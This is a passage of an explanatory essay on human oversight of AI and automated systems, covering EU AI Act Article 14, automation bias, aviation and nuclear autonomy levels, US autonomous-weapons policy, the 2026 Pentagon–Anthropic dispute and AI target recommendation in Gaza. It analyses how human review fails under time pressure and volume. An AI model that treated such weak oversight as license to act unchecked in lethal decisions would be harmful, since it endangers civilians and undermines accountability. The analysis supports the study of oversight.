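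These duties don't apply yet. A revision in July 2026 postponed them from the original dates in August 2026 and August 2027. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products already under safety law, such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, and it requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on the system, especially when it makes recommendations. Awareness is a weak remedy, since people often trust machines even after a warning, as The Straits Times notes. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines another problem, which is that the law unevenly divides the work of countering this bias between the company that makes a system and the organisation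 that uses it. The maker can explain the danger and design a clear display, but the hospital or bank using the system sets the number of cases per hour and decides whether an employee gets into trouble for overruling the software.

The strictest rule in Article 14 applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Both people start from the same match, so a blurred image may mislead them both. National or EU lawmakers can also waive the second check, if they consider it disproportionate, for police, border and asylum authorities, which are likely to be among the main users.

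### Can required oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore do harm by legitimising faulty systems. Suppose a welfare office reassures critics of an error-prone fraud detector by pointing out that an official will review each case, and then buys the detector. If the official misses most of its errors, the review requirement has helped to bring in a system that the office might otherwise have rejected.

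Others have made similar complaints about Article 14. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the law relies on human oversight without evidence that such oversight works. A specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says that too many people regard human oversight as a panacea.

One reply is that oversight fails under particular conditions, which designers can change. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough information, self-control and suitable intentions. An official with two minutes per case and no access to the file lacks at least the information, and the office can provide more time and access to the file. The clinical evidence partly supports this. Endoscopists accepted right corrections about twice as often as wrong ones,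 although the radiologists reading knee scans did worse than their system.

Another reply is that a person does more than catch errors. An applicant can explain an unusual situation to an official, and a court can question the official afterwards. This is a good reason to let people appeal, but a much weaker reason to have someone glance at every case before the decision.

Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, provide evidence that its form of oversight works, and then submit both to public review. He doesn't propose removing the person and letting the algorithm decide alone. Neither reply really conflicts with this proposal. The main difficulty is the work involved, because the evidence has to come from tests with the agency's own staff, and even a good test provides little evidence about rare failures. But Green's scheme would require the agency to do this work before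 using the system, which a bare requirement for oversight does not.

### Levels of authority in aircraft and reactors

Aviation and nuclear regulators have sorted AI systems into levels, much as Sheridan and Verplank did for undersea vehicles. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use scales that roughly correspond as follows:

| What the AI system does | EASA | NRC |
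|---|---|---|
| Informs or advises a person, who decides | Levels 1A and 1B | Level 1 if it can't affect plant safety, Level 2 if it can |
| Carries out what a person directs | Level 2A | No separate level |
| Decides and acts while a person supervises | Level 2B | Level 3 |
| Decides and acts without constant supervision | Levels 3A and 3B | Level 4 |

EASA's 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2. For a system that improves what a pilot sees (Level 1A), the existing rules on display design mostly suffice. If the system helps the pilot choose an action (Level 1B), the applicant must also show that it gives useful explanations when the pilot needs them. At Level 2, the applicant must consider how the pilot and system share tasks and recover from misunderstandings. At Level 3A, a person steps in only after an alert, and at Level 3B, no one supervises the system.

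The NRC introduced its scale in a 2023 strategic plan. The agency expects to examine systems more closely as they rely less on people, but it sets no fixed list of requirements for each level. The scale's first two levels separate advice that could affect safety from advice that couldn't. A program that recommends closing a valve can contribute to an accident even if it only advises, unlike one that schedules paperwork.

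Levels describe what a system does, but someone still has to decide whether it may do it. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), a commentary on air taxis, distinguishes the ability to make a decision from the authority to make it. Its example is an air taxi that meets a thunderstorm while communications are failing and another aircraft is entering the same corridor. It proposes that regulators decide in advance which decisions the software may make, which a person must confirm, and which the software may make in an emergency, subject to later review.

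Nuclear plants have long let machines shut down a reactor on their own. American rules require a reactor's protection system to start automatically when conditions approach a dangerous limit, and no single failure may disable it. These systems use simple logic instead of AI. A common design has four independent channels and shuts the reactor down when any two of them detect a problem, so one broken sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. A needless shutdown is expensive, but usually far less harmful than a missed emergency.

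The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 showed that human control can defeat automatic protection. Emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators misread the reactor's state and cut the flow of water. About half the core melted. Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, which carries the same risk.

### Who selects the target?

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and then review it every year. The requirements below come from the version in force when he gave that order, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

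A weapon is autonomous under the directive if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if the operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group but a model of tank doesn't, so a drone sent to destroy any tank of a certain model would be selecting its own targets.

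Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. The officials check, among other things, that:

- the weapon stays within the intended area and time, and otherwise breaks off or asks the operator
- the military has tested it under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to deceive it
- engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour
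- somebody monitors it for changes in its surroundings or data that could cause failures.

The directive requires "sufficient confidence" and a reduction of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". It sets no maximum error rate and leaves the thresholds to officials.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review. Supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and target equipment rather than people. This second exemption follows the same reasoning as letting a system act as a last resort. But Patriot was being used for this kind of defense when it shot down two friendly aircraft, so a defensive purpose alone doesn't make a weapon safe. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

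The Pentagon's directive does not ban any particular weapon, as an official confirmed to Breaking Defense (2023). Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving that phrase unclear. Flexible wording suits a policy that covers both missile defence and drones hunting tanks, but it also makes violations hard to prove. America's allies use other wording, and The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three formulations among Australia's partners.

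The reviewers may soon have more to do. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The next day, the Army ordered faster fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, two months after Hegseth proposed the command, a further memo set near-term deadlines for it.

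### The dispute over Anthropic's models

In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, over autonomous weapons. Anthropic supplies AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military has used it in operations against Iran. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, Anthropic insisted that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that people should make the final decision to use force. Better technology could resolve the concern about reliability, but the case for human decisions might still hold for a system that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

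The US government's memorandum of June 2026 requires contracts that stop suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). An army has good reason not to depend on software that its supplier might switch off during a battle. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) adds that the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The privacy campaign group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum only pays lip service to civil liberties.

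The two sides disagree more about who may set limits on future use than about current practice. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. If that was accurate, a ban on fully autonomous use would have changed little at the time. But revised targeting doctrine, which the military approved in April 2026 but did not publish, envisions systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It also says that faster warfare and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

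A contractual ban would also need to define "autonomous weapons". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of an agreed definition a critical gap. Under the directive, a missile battery that fires automatically at incoming rockets is autonomous even when its crew can stop it. A supplier that objects to "fully autonomous weapons" may or may not mean to include such a battery.

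### Systems that only recommend targets

Software that finds and ranks targets for an officer can greatly influence who is killed, but it doesn't need the directive's senior review. If the software is part of a weapon, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous as long as the officer selects the targets. If it runs on a computer at headquarters, it may not be part of a weapon system, in which case the directive doesn't apply.

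The most detailed public account concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. They also said a check of several hundred cases had found the system wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

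If the officers' account is right, Lavender was advisory in name only. In twenty seconds, an officer could notice that a target was a woman but couldn't find out whether a man belonged to an armed group, so officers couldn't have corrected most of the errors even if they had tried.

The American military has also pursued speed. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described in 2024 how an Army corps used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources on one screen. About 20 people could do targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. The corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour about whether to strike a target. If the 20 people shared these equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That figure is based on a goal and doesn't show how long officers take in war.

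An invented example shows how volume can affect the human check. Ten analysts work eight hours a day, and 10% of the system's recommended targets are wrong. With half an hour per target the analysts catch 80% of the wrong ones, but with about five minutes they catch only 30%. They never reject a correct target:

| | 160 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time per target | 30 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
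| Correct targets approved | 144 | 900 |
| Wrong targets approved | 3 | 70 |

The analysts approve about six times as many correct targets and more than twenty times as many wrong ones in one column as in the other, although the system is equally accurate in both and a person approves every strike. Testing only the software wouldn't reveal this difference, and requiring human approval wouldn't prevent it.

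The Pentagon's revised doctrine says that AI will increase the tempo of operations, but it also warns against over-reliance on AI output and leaves commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. Speed has military value because a target such as a missile launcher may move before a slow review ends. The case for speed is much weaker when the target is a building, because it cannot move.

In 2026 the Pentagon began investigating a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg doesn't report that AI chose the target, but some targeting experts told it that more automation could help correct such mistakes. They suggest that software could compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. This would be a critiquing system, and a person could check very quickly whether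 a flagged building appears on a map as a school.
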